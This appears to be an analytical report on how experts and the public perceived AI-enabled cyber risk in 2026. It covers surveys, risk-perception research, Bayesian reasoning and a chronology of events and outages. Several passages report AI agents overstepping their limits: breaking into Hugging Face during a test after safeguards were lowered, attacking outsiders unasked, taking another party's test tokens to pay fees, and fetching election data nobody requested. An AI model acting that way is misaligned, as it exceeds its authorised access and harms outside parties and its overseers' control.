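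In this group, 87% identified "AI-related vulnerabilities" as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity* gives this figure in a passage about keeping AI tools secure, so many of these leaders may have been thinking of an employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot rather than an attacker who uses AI. AB magazine, a publication for accountants, reports two results from the survey that are easier to interpret. Of the respondents, 94% expected AI to be the biggest driver of change in cybersecurity over the coming year, and 31% lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major incident, up from 26% a year earlier.

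A more recent survey asked about attacks directly. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, after the announcement of Mythos Preview but before the public knew about the July testing incidents. Asked to rank the threats from advanced AI, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries among their top three.

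Only 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, chose to answer the detailed questions on cyberattacks. Of these, 57% expected AI to favour attackers in the near term. Even if the 42 had been a random sample, the true share could be from about 42% to 72%, so this is hardly a consensus. 88% also expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defenders, which is compatible with the first view if attackers gain first.

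Asked about the main challenges, 70% of the experts put the speed of attacks in their top three, and 68% included the lower barrier for unskilled attackers. Their written comments were mostly about old weaknesses. One wrote that the highest-risk targets "aren't well-resourced enterprises" but small operators of essential services, such as water and rural power. The experts' views match what investigators have seen, except on unskilled attackers, where the experts are more confident than the evidence from trials and incidents justifies.

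### Scoring the specialists

Few of these answers can be scored as forecasts, because a forecast needs a date, a test and a probability. "57% expect attackers to gain" means that 57% of the people asked hold that view, not that it has a 57% chance of being right, and nobody defined a gain. Suppose one expert had given a 70% chance that the NCSC would report a rise in AI-assisted attacks by the end of November 2026, and another had given 30%. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the NCSC did report a rise by then, the first expert would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

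Judged loosely, specialists have predicted the kind of attack well. The NCSC forecast that AI would mainly improve existing methods, and the experts in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey expected greater scale and speed rather than novelty. The attacks of autumn 2026 matched both predictions.

Specialists have been worse at predicting the pace, and have often underestimated it. Mythos Preview was well ahead of AISI's 4.7-month trend, though AISI had not offered that trend as a forecast. Cotra, who studies such trends professionally, has admitted to underestimating AI more than once.

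### Where specialists and the public differ

Both groups worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of the public were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked specialists in the cyber group whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace. Of these specialists, 48% thought it depended on how the system was built, and nobody was highly confident that they could.

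The groups differ most clearly in how fast they expect AI to improve. YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at creating software, a skill close to hacking. About 34% thought AI was already better, and 37% thought it would be better in ten years. The public therefore expected almost no progress in a decade, while the best models were finishing longer tasks every few months. Public fear of AI hacking does not seem to come from a belief that capability is growing quickly.

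Specialists also have reasons to sound worried. A chief information security officer who reports a growing threat has a better case for a larger budget and can point to the warning if someone later breaks in. The World Economic Forum wrote its report with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells security services. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey.

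These interests don't explain all the answers. Experts who wanted to sell new products would have little reason to blame poor basic security, which the wholesaler could improve by installing free patches. Many experts also see attacks that never reach the news. Their opinions deserve more weight than the public's on how attacks work, but somewhat less on how much everyone should spend to stop them.

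### Why one event can outweigh many

In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, people listened to lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and others had the reverse. Of the 99 people who then judged whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another group, asked to write down the names they remembered, recalled an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones.

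Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991) that how easily people remember examples can affect their judgment more than how many they remember. They asked some people to recall six occasions when they had been assertive and others to recall twelve. Those asked for twelve struggled to find them and rated themselves as less assertive. One attack that comes to mind instantly may therefore be more persuasive than a dozen that take effort to recall.

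The owner of the tile wholesaler easily remembers that an AI agent helped rob South Korean banks. The small firms that lost their files to ordinary ransomware the same month never made the news. The owner may therefore overestimate the risk of attacks by AI agents and underestimate the risk from the stray password in the forgotten file. Availability can also make people too calm, because dangers that get little publicity are harder to recall.

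But ease of recall does not explain why some disasters are forgotten within a week. Paul Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, found that people's feelings about a hazard depend largely on how much they dread it and how unknown it is. Dread is strongest for dangers that seem uncontrollable and catastrophic, and a hazard is unknown when it is new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. Slovic argued that people also treat an accident as a sign of what may come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because everyone understands trains, while a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can look like the first of many. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power across the United States.

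People may well treat AI agents the same way. The agents are new, their developers can't fully explain what they do, and copies of one agent can attack thousands of companies. On Slovic's account, an agent that breaks into a single online shop could cause more alarm than a gang that does greater damage by hand. People would be reacting to what the break-in suggests about the future, so counting its victims wouldn't show whether they had overreacted.

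Neither idea explains much about how the news reaches people. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Roger Kasperson and colleagues, 1988) compares society to a chain of signal stations. Scientists, reporters, agencies, campaigners and friends each pass on a message about a danger, and can strengthen or weaken it. The public's response then has further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new rules, which can spread to companies not involved in the original event. A small software firm might lose customers because a competitor's product was hacked.

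This framework helps trace how a story grew, but it predicts little because it fits any outcome. Panic can be attributed to stations amplifying the risk, and indifference to stations weakening it. To test the framework, a researcher would have to predict which messages will grow. Plausible predictors include novelty, disagreement among experts and a named victim.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999) described two ways a belief can reinforce itself. In the first, people who know little about a danger take other people's worry as evidence, and their own worry then becomes evidence for the next person. In the second, people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet or play along to avoid seeming ignorant or heartless. Kuran and Sunstein called people who deliberately start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". Their examples of cascades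 included the alarm over chemical waste at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, in the late 1970s.

Suppose 100 shop owners hear that AI agents are attacking shops. Five look into it and are worried by what they find, and the other 95 are worried because everyone else is. A pollster would find 100 worried people, but their answers would provide only five people's worth of evidence about the threat, and even less if all five had read the same security company's report.

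A cascade can also start from a real danger, so finding one does not show that the fear is false. Kuran and Sunstein wanted governments to rely more on expert assessment to avoid spending money on exaggerated risks. Relying on experts works less well when they learn of attacks late, disagree with one another, or sell products meant to fix the problem.

### Experiments with news of cyberattacks

Experiments can separate the effect of the news from everything else that happens in a year. Researchers show randomly chosen people a report of an attack, then compare their answers with those of people who saw a different report or none.

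In *Cyberterrorism* (2017), Michael Gross, Daphna Canetti and Dana Vashdi exposed people in Israel to simulated cyberattacks by terrorists. The simulations increased their anxiety and sense of danger, and made them more willing to support surveillance and a forceful response. Both attacks that killed people and attacks that caused only financial losses had these effects.

For *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* (2021), Keren Snider, Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 1,022 Israelis scripted television reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure. Some people saw a deadly attack and others saw one that killed nobody. Exposure raised support for strict cybersecurity rules by making people feel more threatened. Those who saw a deadly attack leaned towards requiring the government to warn citizens, while those who saw a non-lethal one were more likely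 to favour government oversight.

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2022) extended the method to the United States and Britain in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*. They showed 1,848 people in the three countries news reports of cyber or conventional attacks. Only deadly cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger accounted for more of this effect than fear did. People evidently distinguish between attacks by how much harm they do, at least when deciding whether to support military retaliation.

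These experiments are good evidence that a single news report can change how people feel. They are weaker evidence about lasting concern, because the researchers measured reactions soon after people watched the report. Outside an experiment, a report also competes with other news, and people can ignore it. The attackers in the reports were human terrorists, so the experiments can't show how people would react to an AI attacker. It might cause more fear, as Slovic's theory suggests, or less, because there would be nobody to be angry with.

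### When a strong reaction is reasonable

It can be rational to change one's mind a great deal after one event, if it is the first of its kind. Before October 2026, the owner of the wholesaler might have thought there was a 20% chance that AI agents could break into companies without step-by-step help. If they could, the owner might expect a 50% chance of a credible public report within the year. If they couldn't, the chance of such a report, through some error, might be 2%. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the first report are

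(0.20 / 0.80) × (0.50 / 0.02) = 6.25

which is a probability of 86%. The owner has moved 66 points because of one event and has made no mistake.

A second, independent report of the same quality would raise the probability to just over 99%, a further 13 points. Another article about the first investigation should not raise it. A rational public would therefore react strongly to the first good evidence, much less to later cases, and not at all to repeat coverage. It would also calm down when an investigator withdrew a claim. If people instead judge the danger by how easily they recall an example, each vivid retelling will frighten them again, and their fear will fade as they forget the story, whether or not the danger has passed.

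The calculation applies only to whether such attacks are possible, not to how common they are. A shop owner can't conclude from one break-in that an attack on their own shop is likely this month unless they know how many shops the agents tried.

This also makes steady poll results harder to interpret. Someone who already believed in 2025 that AI could carry out cyberattacks would have learned little from the first proof, so their concern might reasonably have stayed the same. Another person who gave the same answers might never have heard about the attacks. To tell these two people apart, pollsters would have to ask what people had heard and how likely they thought an attack was, as well as how worried they felt.

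## How concern moved around particular events in 2026

Pollsters asked too rarely in 2026 to measure the public's reaction to any single event. Hearings, official statements and open letters have dates, though, so they can be compared with what people knew about the threat at the time and what they learned later. They show how worried politicians, companies and journalists were, which is only a rough guide to how worried the public was. The alarm over Mythos Preview in April came about five months before officials saw AI-assisted attacks rise. Probably the strongest reaction of the year came in November, to a week of outages that, as far as anyone knows, no attacker caused.

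### Mythos Preview: alarm without an attack

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, there were no known attacks using it. The evidence of its capability was Anthropic's report of thousands of zero-days and AISI's tests on simulated networks. The UK government responded with an open letter to businesses, and the model soon came up in Congress.

In written testimony dated 21 May, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that state and local governments were not yet fully equipped to deal with models like Mythos. Governments might get a preview of such a model, but the time between limited release and wide availability was shrinking, leaving software makers little time to write patches. The witness thought the usual practice of patching once a month was no longer enough.

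On 4 June, a House subcommittee held a hearing on frontier models and AI coding tools. The witnesses listed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) include people from Google, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the start-up Corridor Security, all with a commercial interest in how Congress sees AI. According to Legis1, Sandra Joyce of Google testified that the company had confirmed for the first time that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The criminals probably didn't have Mythos Preview, given the limits on access. But about two months after the model was announced, there was evidence that criminals were using AI for the kind of work that had made it alarming.

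Jack Cable, Corridor's chief executive, told the same hearing that only 6% of 1,500 flaws disclosed with the help of Anthropic's model, or 90, had a fix. In November, VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's ledger found that 217 of 5,083 flaws, or about 4%, had been fixed. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers fixed 127 flaws in five months while Anthropic reported almost 3,600 more.

A good warning can look foolish afterwards if people act on it and prevent the harm. In this case, most of the flaws stayed open and attacks rose anyway. The NCSC dates the rise to September, and by October an open-weight model could match the successor to Mythos Preview in some of AISI's tests. The alarm gave defenders several months' notice.

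It was less helpful about what to do. Most of the autumn's attackers used cheap models against old weaknesses, so the owner of the tile wholesaler could have kept many of them out by installing a two-year-old patch. But an owner who read in April that AI could find unknown flaws in every major operating system might have decided that patching was pointless.

### The July break-ins and the "limited window"

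On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. An entry dated 24 July in *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection*, the House Homeland Security Committee's list of announcements, reported that members of Congress had taken part in a war game on AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. Such an exercise takes more than three days to organise, so the spring's alarm is more likely than the break-in to have prompted it.

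The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 signatories of an open letter on 27 August. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports that the signatories saw a "limited window" to strengthen defences before attackers used AI against organisations ranging from hospitals to technology firms.

The letter came five weeks after the disclosure, but it warned about people using AI to attack, not about AI systems attacking without being asked to. Better defences at a hospital would not stop a developer's AI agents from acting outside a test.

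The letter proved to be a good forecast. The website campaign that Fagerland later uncovered began on 25 September, 29 days after the letter, and the attacks on South Korean banks began at about the same time. Many companies therefore had about a month to prepare, which is enough time to change default passwords and install missing patches, but not to replace a hospital's old computers.

Congress took longer to deal with the break-ins themselves. On 2 December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee heard from experts about a series of hacks by AI agents. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that by then the incidents involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Democrats promised investigations and new rules once the next Congress began in January. Members of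 both parties had already outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties for breaking the rules. The summer break and the midterm elections probably explain some of the delay.

Witnesses disagreed about whether to be alarmed by AI or by the people running it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours technological progress, said that the incidents "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the test environments, given the agents their credentials and supervised the runs. METR has also attributed the break-ins partly to companies lowering their safeguards for tests. This explains how the agents could get out, but doesn't fully explain why they then attacked.

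The dispute has legal consequences. Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress writes new ones. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may be one that does. Johnson notes that it requires intent to enter a computer without permission, and in many of these cases no human had asked for a break-in. Chilson proposed holding the operators of AI systems to a standard of reasonable care. Earlier in the year, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had suggested that Congress make developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents.

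### "Black October"

It is unclear who first called October 2026 "Black October". On 27 October, The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) reported that people in the technology industry were using the name on online forums for a run of software flaws and data breaches. A Reddit thread about these events had more than 1,300 upvotes, and one user called the previous 48 hours the most serious in the history of cybersecurity. Two days later, Lake attributed the name to "cybersecurity experts". Some of the forum users may well be experts, but Lake's readers could easily think that specialists had assessed the month and agreed on a name.

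Between them, the two articles connect the name with very different events:

| Event | What it was | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| php2shell | Flaws in PHP, which attackers went on to use | Public from 20 October |
| GitLab, a platform for developing software | A critical flaw, for which the company issued a patch | Patch in October |
| AOMEI Backupper, a backup program | An attack through the maker's update servers | April to July |
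| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | An AI system attacking outsiders unasked | July |
| An OpenAI agent and a cryptocurrency wallet | An agent taking someone else's test tokens, worth very little, to pay fees for a coding task | In the news in October |
| Claude and Georgia's election data | A model reading public data unasked | In the news in October |
| South Korean banks | A criminal attack with AI agents | Late September to early October |

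Several of these events took place months before October, but people heard about all of them at roughly the same time. Many disclosures in one month do not necessarily mean many attacks that month. The Daily Dot made a related point about software flaws, which someone can find and fix without an attack. Some of the Reddit users were also sceptical. They thought that prompt patching, monitoring and a second login step would still be enough, or that AI was only making old flaws easier to find.

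The Georgia story changed within about a day. On the weekend of 24 and 25 October, Anthropic told Axios that a Claude model had bypassed a paywall to reach election data held by the state. The model had been working on a statistics project inside the company, and nobody had asked it to fetch the data. On Monday, the office of Georgia's secretary of state said Anthropic had confirmed that the model did not bypass a paywall. It had used the state's public Data Hub to look up vote totals. Anthropic and the state agree that the model never accessed the voter registration system or individual voters' records.

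The corrected story was only that a model had looked up public statistics without being asked. That is of some interest to people who study how well AI systems follow instructions, but it would hardly have made national news. The first version involved an AI system, a broken barrier and election data, nine days before the midterm elections. Anyone who saw only that version may still believe it.

The mistake is also an exception to the rule that companies' admissions deserve more trust than their boasts. Anthropic made its own model look worse than it was, presumably because it spoke before working out exactly what the model had done.

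October seems to have been an unusually bad month, though mostly for reasons that the forum users didn't give. Breach reports in Japan had jumped even before php2shell became public. According to The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026), the insurance firm Marsh later said that its clients had reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. The difference is too large to be chance if the incidents were independent. However, php2shell became public at the start of those two weeks in October, and nervous clients may have reported failed attempts that they would have ignored in May. The people who sensed a change were therefore probably right, but several of their examples were poor evidence for it.

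### Four weekdays of outages

On Thursday 12 November, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world. On Friday, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the United States for four and a half hours, the longest nationwide halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The halt disrupted more than 18,000 flights and a million passengers, according to Reuters' *US plans to announce cause of outage* (2026). On Monday, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed online transactions at several large banks, and another at United Airlines delayed about 150 flights. On Tuesday, Apple and Marriott had problems with customer services, and a classified internal network slowed at the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's largest spy agency.

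Many people suspected that the outages were an attack. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that members of both parties feared foreign adversaries were secretly responsible. Hawley told reporters that if the outages were a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". *Hawley calls for Congress to be briefed on outages affecting consumers* (Saul, 2026) describes some senators as alarmed.

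The suspicion was understandable, because the news had been full of AI-driven attacks for a month and the FBI issued its warning about ARTEX on the same Friday that the flights stopped.

By that night, officials had said there was no indication of a cyberattack on the FAA and no connection with the Microsoft outage (Konkel, 2026, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*). But Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, then said on television that AI might have been responsible, citing conversations with technology executives he did not name. President Trump told reporters "It's fine", while Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the incidents "unsettling" but unrelated.

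An early denial is weak evidence that no attack happened, because investigators have barely started. Suppose someone thought on Friday afternoon that there was a 30% chance of an attack. If investigators would find signs of a real attack only 20% of the time on the first evening, hearing that evening that they had found none should lower the estimate to about 26%. If they would find signs 90% of the time within five days, hearing the same thing the next Wednesday should lower the original 30% to about 4%.

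### What officials told Congress

That Wednesday, 18 November, the House Homeland Security Committee held its annual hearing on worldwide threats. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the outages were not an orchestrated attack by a foreign actor, which did not rule out criminals. Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, went further and said that there was no sign of malicious activity in any of the incidents, which the bureau's cyber teams had been investigating "from day one". Mullin was now 98% confident that adversaries were not involved.

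Clayton said the timing of the outages "can raise questions, and it should", according to *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026). He blamed the outages on faster patching and upgrading, and on networks that combine equipment from several decades. *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) similarly reports that officials tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching.

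Hawley's argument from coincidence is weaker than it sounds. Suppose 200 US companies and agencies are so large that an outage can make national news, and each has one such outage every two years, or 100 a year in total. If the outages all fall on weekdays, at random, the chance of at least one on a given weekday is about 32%, and a run of four or more weekdays in a row with an outage would happen about twice a year by luck.

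Most of those runs would go unnoticed, because few of the outages would be serious. The November run began with two very serious ones, and reporters and the public then looked for more. In another week, the problems at Apple and Marriott would not have looked like part of a national emergency. The Apple failure drew complaints from a few thousand of its hundreds of millions of users, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026), and Marriott's customers had trouble signing in.

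The calculation does not explain why Microsoft and the FAA had rare failures on consecutive days. The timing was bad luck, and investigators have since published separate causes for the two failures.

### What the investigations found

A bug that had been in Microsoft's data centres since July caused a worldwide outage, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). On the evening of 11 November, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams to the servers that also handle Outlook. Some of those servers were already out of action for another reason, and the extra traffic triggered the bug, which made servers run out of memory. Other automatic systems then sent the traffic to healthy servers, which also ran out of memory. At the peak, more than 80% of the servers behind Outlook were not responding.

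Microsoft took more than 15 hours to realise it had a serious problem and another 15 to start releasing a fix. Engineers tried undoing recent updates, but this didn't help because the bug was months old. Tests had missed it because the lab's traffic and hardware didn't match real conditions.

The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave the agency's explanation to another House committee on 1 December. Technicians had tried and failed to install a new router, a device that directs network traffic, in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, although a flaw in the fibre-optic line was causing trouble. This caused a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network and made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of 22 regional control centres. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026)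 adds that the contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Neither account involves an attacker. AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill* reports 16,000 cancelled flights.

| Date | Organisation | Cause given | Link to flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Bug present since July, triggered by rerouted traffic | None in Microsoft's account |
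| 13 November | FAA | Forced installation of a router on a flawed line | None in the FAA's account |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | None confirmed |
| 16 November | United Airlines | "Technology issue" | None known |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | None known |
| 17 November | Marriott | "Technical issue" | None known |
| 17 November | NSA | Routine maintenance | Yes, according to Clayton |

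These findings rule out an attack on Microsoft or the FAA about as firmly as such findings can, because they give a detailed alternative explanation rather than just reporting no sign of an attack. For the smaller outages, the public has only brief statements from the organisations themselves, which would rather not admit to having been hacked, but the FBI's investigators agreed with their statements.

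### How AI can cause outages without an attack

Clayton linked the NSA outage to patches for a PHP flaw, evidently php2shell, that researchers had found with AI. If Clayton is right, AI contributed to an outage without an attack. AI finds flaws, so software makers issue more patches, administrators rush to install them, and some patches break something.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly patch failures can increase. An agency installs 500 patches a month, and one in every 1,000 causes a serious failure, so it averages one serious failure every two months. AI then triples the number of patches to 1,500 a month. Staff have less time to test each one, which doubles the risk per patch to one in 500. The agency now averages three serious failures a month, six times as many as before.

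More outages also make alarming runs much more common. In the earlier example of 200 large organisations, twice as many outages would increase runs of four or more weekdays from about two a year to about ten.

The risk is greatest in old systems. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing computers not designed for today's threats, while AI keeps finding serious flaws in them. Clayton described systems that fail to come back as expected after an upgrade, or fail to pass work to one another.

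The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it in November is thin. The NSA outage is the only one that a named official has linked to a flaw found by AI, and the NSA's own statement mentioned only scheduled maintenance. The Washington Sun reported that the NSA and Wall Street executives had privately told members of Congress that fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems, but Reuters could not verify this. The explanation doesn't fit the two largest outages. Microsoft's bug dated from July, and the FAA was replacing old copper lines as part of an overhaul that began in 2025.

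Staff cuts are another possible cause. The FAA lost jobs in 2025, United had been cutting managers, and Microsoft had offered buyouts to a quarter of its workforce a month before its outage. There is no evidence that these cuts led to the failures. Liz Fong-Jones, who has worked on software resilience for 20 years, told Reuters that part of a system's resilience comes from people who have experience with it. If she is right, staff cuts and hurried patching would each make the other more harmful.

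Mullin proposed asking companies to tell customers before large upgrades, so that customers could prepare and would not mistake a failed upgrade for an attack. This would take little effort and might well calm people. But it would be harmful if people concluded that patches are dangerous. If the owner of the tile wholesaler hears that a patch disrupted the NSA, he or she may leave the gateway unpatched for another year.

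### Real attacks that drew less notice

One of the few clear attacks included in the "Black October" list was on AOMEI Backupper. According to The Daily Dot, attackers altered files on the software maker's update servers between April and July 2026 and used them to deliver malicious software. Customers who kept the program up to date may have been the most exposed. There is no sign that AI was involved. The attack began in the same month as the alarm over Mythos Preview and ended before the "limited window" letter. By the time it became widely known, it was one item on a list headed by php2shell.

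Other real incidents that autumn attracted less attention than the outages. Nextgov, which published DiMolfetta's report, wrote in October that officials suspected Iran of a series of cyberattacks on freezers at military bases. It also reported that a hacktivist group had claimed responsibility for a leak of Department of Homeland Security employees' contact details and job information. Even Marsh's count of 105 incidents reached many readers in the middle of an article about outages that hackers had not caused.

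A nationwide halt to flights affects a million people at once, while a stolen staff list does no visible damage until someone uses it. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, and the rules do not always require them to report. At the hearing on 2 December, Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology warned that without stronger reporting rules, private companies' incidents might reach the government only "in some soda straw way". White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Leiserson called for a 2022 law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure to take effect. Until that law takes effect, politicians will tend to react to the failures that everyone can see.

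Leiserson also used an outage as an example. *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), the institute's summary of his testimony, lists three recent cyber incidents alongside one technology failure. Grouping them makes some sense, because an organisation needs backups and experienced staff to recover from either, but they need different prevention. Catching hackers would not have kept the flights running on 13 November, nor would testing routers have protected AOMEI's customers.

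The newest alarm, like the one in April, is about a capability. On 3 December, the NSA warned that AI might soon make current cybersecurity standards obsolete, and hours later large technology firms urged companies to adopt new encryption, according to PBS News' *Tech companies issue warning on AI threats to encryption and cybersecurity* (2026). The same day, a House subcommittee announced a hearing, due on 10 December, on AI threats, encryption and "Major IT Failures" (House Homeland Security Committee, *Not If, But When*). The hearing will therefore cover the November outages alongside AI attacks, three weeks after officials testified that no attacker had caused the outages.

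### The episodes compared

In the table, alarm is "early" if it came before the attacks it was about, "late" if it came once people could no longer prevent the harm, and "misdirected" if it was about the wrong cause.

| Episode | Real attack? | Known harm | Reaction | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | No | None | Open letter from the UK government; testimony in Congress | Early, by about five months |
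| AI break-ins during tests, July | Yes, though nobody ordered them | Intrusion at Hugging Face; none in AISI's test | House hearing after four months; draft legislation | Proportionate, but late |
| "Limited window" letter, August | No single attack | None | More than 100 signatories | Early, by about a month |
| "Black October" | Some attacks, along with flaws and AI errors | Stolen bank customers' data; limited known damage from php2shell | Forum threads and press coverage | Partly misdirected |
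| Outages, 12 to 17 November | No sign of one | More than 18,000 flights disrupted; Microsoft services down for over a day | Statements by the president and cabinet; testimony in Congress | Misdirected |
| AOMEI Backupper, April to July | Yes | Malicious software sent through an update system | Little until October | Late |
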